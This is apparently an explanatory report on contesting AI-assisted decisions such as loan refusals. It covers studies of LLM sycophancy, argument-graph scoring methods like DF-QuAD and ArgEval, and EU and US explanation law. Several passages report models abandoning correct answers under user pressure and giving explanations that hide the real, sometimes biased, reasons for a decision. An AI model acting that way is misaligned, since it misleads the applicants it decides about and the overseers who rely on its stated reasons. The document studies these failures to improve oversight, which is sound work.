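In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) separately measured how models respond to mistaken and valid feedback. Five Gemini models each received 20 finished reports or calculations and one piece of feedback on each. Fifteen drafts were acceptable and got a mistaken complaint, and five were flawed and got a valid correction.

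Bui also tested a remedy. Before reading the feedback, the model writes down its main claims, what it has checked and how confident it is. If someone then complains vaguely about a claim it was confident in, it keeps the work and asks what went wrong. If the complaint is specific, it checks. The first row below is a hypothetical comparison:

| | Acceptable drafts spoiled (of 75) | Flawed drafts fixed (of 25) | Acceptable drafts afterwards (of 100) |
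|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring all feedback | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Ordinary model | 41 | 24 | 58 |
| Claims recorded after reading the feedback | 34 | 24 | 65 |
| Claims recorded before reading the feedback | 9 | 23 | 89 |

The ordinary models accepted nearly every valid correction, yet they did worse than if they had ignored every correction. A lender that measured only how often its chatbot accepted valid corrections would think the chatbot excellent, but if it measured only how many correct answers were spoiled by invalid corrections, it would prefer one that never accepts corrections.

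The 23 and 24 are rough because the valid corrections came from only five drafts. The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled one acceptable draft with the remedy and none without it, so the benefit came from the weaker models. In another test, Bui simply told models to stand firm, and they resisted more mistaken hints but also rejected more valid ones.

How much harm a chatbot does by yielding also depends on how many of the challenged answers were right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula. If a is the share of answers that were right before the challenge, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

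change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Lee challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so these changes raised it by 5.7 points. With an initial accuracy of 90%, the same rates would have lowered it by about 8 points. For a lender, the equivalent of initial accuracy is the share of correct decisions among those that applicants challenge, which may be lower than the share among all its decisions.

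When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens, the same model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers. With more room, models could work through the question again, but that doesn't help when the question lacks the information they need. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested short factual questions and found that bare objections unsettled right answers but almost never corrected wrong ones. Of 81 errors that remained after one request to answer again, stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Stating a plausible wrong answer often made right answers wrong. Asking "Are you sure?" might therefore get a chatbot to redo its arithmetic, but it doesn't supply new facts, such as that the applicant has repaid a debt.

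Users can correct a model more effectively with evidence than with insistence, though models may discount evidence from the person who benefits. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers when a user merely suggested a wrong one. Given a reference note with evidence, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same note as their own opinion, the models corrected 40% to 56%. Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at accepting evidence. On one set of questions, it reduced how often Llama 3.1 yielded to pressure by 33 points and how often it used evidence by about 50.

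Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models claims that contradicted their answers, half of them correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the claims when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, which was easier both to mislead and to correct, the figures were 78% and 98%.

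A model that resists false assertions does not necessarily accept corrections. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test with questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false assertions least often but accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted substantially more corrections.

User pressure may sway a model most in borderline cases. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed moral judgments to eleven leading models. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Sonnet 5 reversed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than without the comment. On the ten cases where its verdicts were most evenly split, the effect was 91.7 percentage points. If loan decisions work the same way, an applicant just below the cut-off could get a different result by being more assertive.

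In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) graded 103,939 replies and found that whether a model gave in to the user depended mainly on how hard the user's claim was to verify and whether the model's safety training covered it, and hardly at all on the user's tactics. A chatbot can't verify "I repaid that debt" from the conversation, so someone else has to check the supporting document, and something has to determine how much it counts.

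### Calculating a decision from arguments

One method has a language model write arguments for and against a decision, then uses a fixed formula, rather than the model's own judgment, to calculate the result. The arguments form a graph called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which contains a claim, such as "Approve this loan", and arguments that support or attack the claim or one another. Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the other arguments are factored in.

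A common formula is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines all the attacks on a claim into one number, and all the supports into another. For arguments with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on,

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

With no arguments on one side, the combined strength is 0. DF-QuAD then moves the claim's base score b towards 1 if the support S is stronger, or towards 0 if the attack A is stronger:

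- if S ≥ A, final score = b + (1 − b)(S − A)
- if A > S, final score = b − b(A − S)

Suppose "Approve" starts at 0.5, and the lender approves any application that ends above 0.5. The credit score attacks approval with a strength of 0.6, and a steady job supports it with 0.4. The applicant then adds proof of having repaid the debt, with a strength of 0.5:

| | Attack | Support | Score for "Approve" | Decision |
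|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 | Refuse |
| After | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 | Approve |

Here, unlike in a conversation, the applicant can see exactly what the proof changed. Any strength above one third would have been enough for approval. The 0.55 measures the balance of the arguments, not the probability of repayment.

The applicant could also attack an argument instead of the claim. If the credit score of 580 might belong to someone else, a letter from the credit bureau could attack the credit-score argument with a strength of 0.8. That would lower the argument's strength from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12 and, even without the proof of repayment, raise "Approve" to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.12) = 0.64. If the lender confirmed the mistake, it should delete the argument, which would raise "Approve" to 0.70.

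### From one claim to a shared set of rules

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArgLLMs, a method that combines language models with argument graphs. Given separate prompts, the model writes a short argument for a claim and another against it. It then rates how likely each argument is to be valid, and DF-QuAD calculates the result from these ratings. In a larger version, the model also argues for and against each of the first two arguments.

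They tested seven main models on true-or-false claims about common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. Accuracy was about the same as with a chain of thought. With GPT-4o mini and the smaller graph, it was 81%, 74% and 71% on the three sets, compared with 79%, 75% and 72% for the chain of thought. In one example, a model had wrongly rejected a claim because it gave a fallacious counterargument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict.

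Freedman and colleagues proved that a correction under DF-QuAD never moves a claim's score in the wrong direction. For example, adding or strengthening an argument in favour of a claim can't lower its score. But a correction may have no effect. If one attack has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 however strong the others are, so a loan applicant who refuted a second attack would not change the result. This makes sense if the first attack is that the applicant is legally too young to borrow, but not if the model was overconfident in giving that attack a strength of 1.

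*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses documents in place of arguments that the model makes up. It searches for passages relevant to a claim and has a language model label each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The model also labels how the passages relate to one another. Every passage starts with a score of 0.5, and users can change a passage's score or label. On health claims, ArgRAG with GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages was right 89.8% of the time. The same model was right 83.8% of the time without documents and 67.0% of the time when it just read the passages before answering.

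ArgRAG avoids the problem of corrections without effect by using another formula, called quadratic energy. It subtracts the sum of the attacks from the sum of the supports to get E, and for positive E the final score is

b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²)

Negative values of E lower the score in the same way. This formula would also lead to a refusal at first, with a score of 0.48, and an approval after the proof of repayment, with a score of 0.54. But if the proof had a strength of only 0.3, the two formulas would lead to different decisions. DF-QuAD would combine the supports into 0.58, just below the attack of 0.6, giving a score of 0.49 and a refusal. Quadratic energy would add the supports to get 0.7, giving a score of 0.505 and an approval. A fixed formula makes the calculation predictable, but someone has to choose it, and that choice can decide a close case.

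ArgLLMs and ArgRAG support only local correction, which changes one case. Both build a new graph for each case, so if a model gives too much weight to short employment histories, every affected applicant has to object separately. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which also allows global correction, where a change made because of one case carries over to others.

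ArgEval starts with general documents, such as medical guidelines or a lender's policies. A language model lists the possible decisions and builds one general graph of arguments for each. Every argument has a condition for when it applies. For a loan, "The employment history is short" might apply only to people with less than a year in their job. For each new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. Someone who lowers the score of the employment argument therefore changes the result for everyone it applies to.

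### The brain-tumour experiment

Dejl, Williams and Toni tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They created 360 fictional patients by combining different ages, sexes, tumour locations, levels of general fitness and results of a genetic test. They included sex as a distraction, since it shouldn't affect treatment. For each patient, they labelled nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist had helped write and had also reviewed. This gave 3,240 labels.

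The researchers compared eight versions of ArgEval with two alternatives. One asked a language model directly for a score for each treatment, and the other was a version of ArgLLMs that built new graphs for every patient. All of them had access to the same four clinical guidelines. The number of tokens that a model writes is a rough measure of cost:

| | gpt-oss-20b: labels matched | gpt-oss-20b: tokens written | Qwen3-30B: labels matched | Qwen3-30B: tokens written |
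|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 87.8% | 6.6 million | 86.3% | 5.4 million |
| Adapted ArgLLMs | 84.3–86.8% | 20–23 million | 82.2–86.2% | 22–26 million |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 0.6–2.3 million | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–1.7 million |

ArgEval needs much less computation because it builds its graphs once and uses the language model only to extract facts about each patient. With Qwen, its best version slightly outperformed the alternatives, but all eight versions averaged 79%, and with gpt-oss they averaged 67%. The settings that worked best with Qwen matched only 70% of the labels with gpt-oss. A hospital or lender would therefore need a good set of labelled cases to find a version that works. The measure is lenient, because a score of 0.49 out of 1 counts as correct for both "not recommended" and "maybe recommended".

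For a case study in correction, the researchers chose a version of the system with middling results and looked at its output for one patient. It had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy too highly. The graph for high-dose radiotherapy included the right objection, that older patients usually do better with a lower dose, but the arguments in favour outweighed it. The researchers raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones. The graph for surgery also contained the right reasons against operating, but the model had failed to apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. To fix this, the researchers clarified the definitions of two facts the model had to extract.

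These changes raised the share of matched labels across all patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. That is about 250 more labels, of which at most nine could belong to the patient the researchers had examined. This is clear evidence that one person's correction can help others. The gain was this large partly because a third of the fictional patients had a tumour in the thalamus, and the same mistake would recur less often in real cases. The researchers also had the correct labels, while someone contesting a real decision has to establish the right answer.

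A mistaken global correction would spread just as widely. Lowering the score for high-dose radiotherapy to suit an older patient could also lower it for a younger one who needs it. The overall improvement doesn't rule out harm to some patients.

### Whether these explanations are faithful by construction

Dejl, Williams and Toni describe explanations drawn from argument graphs as "faithful by construction", and Freedman and colleagues make a similar claim. The claim is true of the final calculation, because anyone with the graph can repeat the arithmetic and get the same decision, which isn't possible with a chain of thought. A loan officer who learns that a refused applicant has repaid a debt can correct the graph and see whether the refusal stands.

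But the formula uses only the scores and the links between arguments. If someone replaced "credit score of 580" with "unusual surname" and kept the 0.6, the result would still be 0.40. So the arithmetic can't show that an argument's words describe what led the model to give it that score.

The model's hidden reasons can affect the argument graph before the calculation begins. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example, a model gave the same debt-to-income ratio different weight when only the applicant's religion differed. In an argument graph, this bias could appear as a debt argument scored 0.8 for one applicant and 0.4 for the other. Both graphs would be faithful to their calculations, but religion would appear in neither. To find the bias, a lender would still need to have the model score pairs of applications that differ only in religion.

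The model also selects which arguments to include. ArgLLMs prompt the model for one argument on each side, so the graph for a loan could contain the credit score and leave out the debt. Freedman and colleagues ran their models with some randomness, so a second attempt could produce different arguments or scores. The lender would need to keep the original graph, because a new one wouldn't necessarily explain the old decision.

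The claim's starting score can leave even more unexplained. ArgLLMs were most accurate when the model also gave the claim a base score, which amounts to an unexplained verdict. With GPT-4o mini and the smaller graph, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points when claims started at a neutral 0.5 instead, as in the loan example. The written arguments evidently didn't contain everything that made the model's judgments accurate. ArgRAG has a similar gap. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system prompts it for an answer directly, and no graph explains that answer.

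ArgEval removes one of these problems because the model scores the arguments before it receives any patient's details. An applicant's religion couldn't change the score of the debt argument in a general graph for loans. Religion could still influence how the model extracts the facts, but the lender can check those facts against the file more easily than it can judge whether 0.6 is a fair score.

### Who may change the graph

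In the worked example, the applicant could get approved without any new evidence by adding "I have worked for the same employer for years" with a strength of 0.4. This repeats the argument about a steady job, but DF-QuAD would count it as a separate reason, raising the combined support to 0.64 and "Approve" to 0.52. If applicants could set the scores, they could get approved by changing those instead of adding an argument.

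Existing tools mostly give users this freedom. In Dejl, Gorur and Toni's *ArgLLM-App* (2026), a public website based on ArgLLMs, users can add arguments, upload documents and change an argument's score with a slider. They can also write an objection in a chat, and the model may turn that objection into an argument. This suits someone exploring their own question, but a lender deals with people who want a particular result.

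One safeguard is to separate proposing a change from accepting it. In *GroundWork* (2026), a system in which people and language models build arguments together, the model's proposals go into a record and change the argument graph only if the human accepts them. A lender could instead let the applicant propose changes and have a loan officer accept them after checking the evidence.

A log helps trace false corrections but doesn't prevent them. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that records every correction a user attempts. The system accepts corrections to any belief it holds with low confidence, even when stored documents contradict them. The paper acknowledges that a hostile user could rewrite all such beliefs without evidence.

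The lender could ask a language model to score new evidence, but the model might yield to the applicant as a chatbot would. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept a rival answer more often when a user offers it as a follow-up than when they judge both answers side by side. A challenge that includes reasoning also persuades them more easily, even if the reasoning is wrong. It would be safer to have the model score all the evidence together, without telling it who submitted what, and to have a person look for duplicates.

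Having the model redraw the graph after a correction creates a similar risk. *Glassbox* (Nowak et al., 2026) demonstrates this feature with a researcher deciding whether to accept another request to review a paper. The researcher raises the score for having enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, and the formula raises the case for accepting from 40% to 52%. The model then redraws the graph and drops an argument about other commitments that the researcher's note had answered, and the case for accepting rises to 63%. Those last 11 points come from the model's judgment, which may be sound or may just defer to the researcher. Three other language models check each graph, and two of them approved this one. For a loan, the lender should at least show the effect of the applicant's correction separately from any changes the model makes.

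Global corrections need stricter control. ArgEval's design suggests letting applicants correct the facts extracted about them while the lender controls the shared arguments and scores. An applicant could still argue that the shared graph treats all seasonal workers unfairly. Before changing the graph in response, the lender could test the change on past applications with known outcomes and count how many decisions improve and how many get worse.

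### Whether ordinary people can use argument graphs

There is little evidence on this. Freedman and colleagues planned evaluations with people, and Dejl, Williams and Toni left user studies to future work. Dejl, Gorur and Toni report no user study of ArgLLM-App, although they limited the graphs it generates to two levels of arguments to avoid overloading people.

*Graphionale* (2026), a study of how graphs of a model's reasons affect people's decisions, began by asking ten people to compare graphs with written explanations and sketch improvements. The participants were graduate students, research scientists and a software engineer who used language models every day, so their preferences are weak evidence of what a typical loan applicant could manage. GPT-5.2 had also made the graphs from existing explanations, so changing a graph would not have recalculated an answer.

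Reading a graph is easier than correcting it. An applicant can probably tell that "You owe $10,000" is out of date, but has no obvious way to judge whether a credit score of 580 should have a strength of 0.6 or 0.4. The corrections in the brain-tumour study required medical knowledge and an understanding of how the software extracted facts. Exploring an AI's reasons can also make people less critical, as He and colleagues found with acting loan officers.

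A useful study would give applicants graphs in which some facts and scores are wrong. Like a test of chatbots, it would have to count the errors people fix and the correct entries they change.

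## What the law requires and how contestation works in practice

European law already requires lenders to explain some decisions and hear objections, although they can choose whether to let applicants correct an argument graph. The main rights come from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its AI Act.

### A right to the procedure actually applied

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate such decisions if, for instance, this is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly agreed. It must then let the applicant request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

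Article 15 lets applicants obtain a copy of their personal data and, at least where Article 22 applies, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated whether this gives applicants a right to an explanation of the decision made about them, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does.

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it showed her a score that implied very good credit. The Vienna court that heard the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the facts, because the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite result. No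 language model was involved, but the explanation had the same fault as a language model's unfaithful explanation of its own output.

The Vienna court's expert wanted the company to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check the explanation.

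The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. If the two assessments did differ, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how the one behind the refusal had reached its result.

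The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and the rest of the standard concerns comprehensibility. But the judgment sets no test of faithfulness. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the customer to verify it. The Court of Justice replied that she could check her recorded data through the general right of access, but it didn't adopt the expert's list or propose another way to check the explanation.

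It did suggest one acceptable form of explanation, telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the refused loan, that could be "With an income of $40,000, you would have got the loan." A lender that uses a language model would have to get this figure by rerunning the model with different incomes, rather than asking it for the figure. A figure the model made up would be just as easy to understand, but it wouldn't describe any threshold the lender had applied.

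Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company raising this objection must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. An authority may therefore be able to check an explanation even when the applicant can't.

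### When a person signs the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a lender might avoid it by having a loan officer approve every refusal. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) made this harder by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling protects applicants less when an officer has real discretion and treats the score as one consideration among several.

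Real and nominal review are hard to tell apart from outside. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants acting as loan officers with help from a GPT-4 chatbot rarely kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Officers like these would formally make the decisions, but the AI would determine most of the results.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that they would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations over the final text come next. The existing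 Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person can ask for an explanation when someone makes a significant decision about them on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so a loan applicant can have this right even when a loan officer signs off on the decision.

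The current text in the European Commission's *Article 86* requires the lender to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This wording requires less faithfulness than the Court's, because a lender might argue that the main elements are the grounds in its letter, whether or not the model used them. A recital, one of the introductory passages that guide interpretation of the Act, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

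*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" also applies to the AI Act. This is plausible because both laws use the word for a similar purpose, though BEUC is a consumer advocate. BEUC also wants official guidelines because it fears the right could otherwise become a formality.

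Article 86 doesn't include a right to contest the decision. BEUC proposes that the applicant first request the explanation and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority could act against the lender without reversing the refusal.

It is also unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But an amending law that the EU published nine days earlier, available on EUR-Lex, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. These sections define high-risk systems and set out the duties of the companies that make and use them.

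The amendments don't postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't settle whether the right already applies, because it lists the rules for Annex III systems under December 2027 and doesn't mention Article 86.

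Another provision could leave some applicants without a right to an explanation for longer. If a high-risk system is already in use when the Chapter III rules take effect, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a scoring system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

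### American notices of refused credit

The United States regulates explanations of credit refusals in more detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An applicant who is refused has a right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's reasons for denying credit must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, so "You didn't reach our minimum score" is not enough. The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. American law therefore requires the explanation to be faithful even when that makes it less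 plausible.

But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One standard phrase on the sample form is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." It doesn't state the income the lender used, so if the lender misread a payslip, the applicant would not see the mistake.

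The commentary also lets lenders choose among foils. To pick the main reasons from a scoring system, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the applicant got 10 points for income and 12 for debt, people who barely passed averaged 18 and 14, and all applicants averaged 20 and 25. Income is the main reason under the first comparison, where it has the largest gap (8 points), and debt is the main reason under the second (13 points). Either notice would be lawful, but only the first comparison comes close to answering why this applicant didn't get the loan.

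Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. But neither law requires the lender to have a person reconsider the refusal.

| | GDPR, as the Court reads it | Article 86 of the AI Act | US credit notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The procedure "actually applied" | Not explicit | The factors actually considered or scored |
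| Comprehensibility | Concise, intelligible and in plain language | "Clear and meaningful" | Specific reasons, preferably no more than four |
| Contrast | A counterfactual may be enough | Not mentioned | The lender may choose which applicants to compare |
| Correct data | Right to see and correct personal data | Not mentioned | Right to see and dispute a credit report |
| Route to challenge | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest | Complaint to an authority | Dispute with the credit agency, but no right to a review of the refusal |

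None of these laws sets a minimum level of faithfulness or a method for measuring it. A lender could have a language model write thousands of refusal letters without testing whether the stated reasons affected the decisions. If the reasons were wrong, the letters would violate Regulation B and the Court's reading of the GDPR, but applicants would have little chance of noticing.

### How much evidence the GDPR already covers

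Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to much of the evidence they need to challenge a decision successfully. They read the right to express a point of view as a right to submit facts the model was never given, such as a new job contract. They also argue that an explanation can be any evidence that helps a person understand the decision. That could include a chance to query the model with other inputs, or information about whether equally good models give different results.

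The case for access to recorded data is the strongest because the Court has confirmed that people must be able to check whether their data are correct. The right to submit further evidence also has a firm basis in Article 22, but the article doesn't specify how much weight the lender must give that evidence.

The judgment partly supports queries, because it accepts counterfactuals as explanations but lets the company choose which ones to disclose. Disagreement among models has the weakest legal basis, because the Court requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and models the lender never used are not part of it. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a recital about minimizing errors, which doesn't create a right by itself.

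They acknowledge that this could be expensive, because a lender would have to train several models that each meet its standards and answer every applicant who sends more evidence. Queries might also expose trade secrets. They reply that the right to contest is worthless without such evidence, and that a lender unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. This answers the objection about cost better than the one about secrecy, although queries can be limited and an authority can examine protected material in confidence.

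### Following a challenge to the end

Suppose a language model refuses the loan because it misread an income of $45,000 on a payslip as $25,000. The lender's letter gives a debt of $10,000 as the only reason. The debt is real, but it didn't affect the decision.

The applicant first needs a notice that gives the reason for the refusal and explains how to object. This notice gives a true fact that sounds like a good reason, so many people would not object. In those cases, the unfaithful explanation prevents a justified challenge from being made, and no one has to reject it.

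An applicant who continues can ask for a copy of their personal data, which the lender has to supply under the GDPR. The copy will include the payslip, but the payslip is correct and the error is in the figure the model took from it. The Court treats a credit profile that a company generates as personal data, so the applicant could probably obtain the wrong figure if the lender had stored it. If the model went straight from the documents to a refusal, there may be no such figure to disclose. Because the letter also points to the wrong place, an applicant with a long file will check the debt first.

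Because the letter mentions only debt, the applicant then submits a statement showing that the monthly payments are small. The statement is true and relevant to whether they can afford the loan, but it doesn't correct the income figure.

The lender must then have someone review the case. Article 22 requires human intervention but doesn't describe the reviewer's powers or method. A reviewer who only considers whether $10,000 is too much debt may uphold the refusal. One who reruns the model without the debt will get another refusal, which could seem to confirm that the applicant is a bad risk. A reviewer who decides the application afresh from the documents is more likely to find the mistake, because they don't rely on the explanation. The reviewer also needs authority to approve the loan, or finding the mistake won't change the result.

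The last step is to correct the system, and here an unfaithful explanation can do harm even after a successful appeal. Suppose the reviewer accepts the statement about monthly payments and approves the loan. The lender's records now show a problem with how the model treats debt. The lender may adjust that and leave the model misreading other people's payslips.

The Dun & Bradstreet customer got stuck near the beginning because the explanation she received implied that her credit was good, which gave her nothing to correct. She had to contest the explanation before she could effectively challenge the assessment. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision because it thought the company had done its duty. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after that first ruling, and few people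 would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. Even then, the national court still had to resolve the case, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### What people expect from an appeal

Australia's AI Ethics Framework includes contestability among its principles. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed responses from people and organisations to the proposed framework. Respondents disagreed about what contestability involves, but generally saw it as a way to protect individuals and thought it should resemble the ways people already challenge human decisions.

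In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 participants versions of a loan decision with or without explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest the result. Explanations made people feel more fairly informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

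Explanations and appeals therefore seem to meet different needs, and a lender can't replace one with the other. But the experiment measured perceptions in an imagined case, and an appeal that almost never reversed a wrong refusal might still make the procedure seem fairer. To find out whether appeals work, a lender would have to plant known errors in test files and count how many its reviewers correct and how many correct refusals they overturn.

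### Whether audits would protect people better

Some philosophers doubt that individual explanations are the right thing to demand. Huang and Grote summarize several of their arguments, including that a right to explanation requires more transparency from algorithms than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. Such a double standard could lead institutions to make worse choices, such as keeping a less accurate human process because nobody requires the same kind of explanation for it.

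The comparison with people has some force, because a loan officer who refuses an application may also give a reason that did not cause the refusal, as participants did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Appeals against officials usually examine whether the stated reason justifies the decision, not whether it was the real cause.

However, a lender can rerun a model on a corrected file with everything else unchanged, which it can't do with a loan officer. It is reasonable to ask for this check, since it takes little work and is possible only with machines. The objection is stronger against demands for a full account of a model's internal computation, which would take far more work, and no official could give such an account of their own thinking either.

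Another argument is that explanations are hard for applicants to use. Interpreting them can require knowledge of statistics and lending. Applicants also have to find the error themselves, whereas experts can test a system's overall reliability on everyone's behalf. Huang and Grote compare relying on such experts to public trust in science, which depends on the institutions that check results. But they don't conclude that audits should replace contestation.

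Audits work better for some errors. Small biases like those that Arcuschin and colleagues found show up only across many pairs of applications, so no applicant could discover one from a single letter. An audit also protects people who never appeal, and it doesn't depend on the model's account of its reasons.

But an audit could approve a model that is right about most applicants and leave the others with no remedy. It might test how often the model misreads payslips, but it wouldn't normally find the payslip that led to this refusal. The applicant knows what they earn, so the lender could catch the mistake by showing them the income it used and asking whether it is right.
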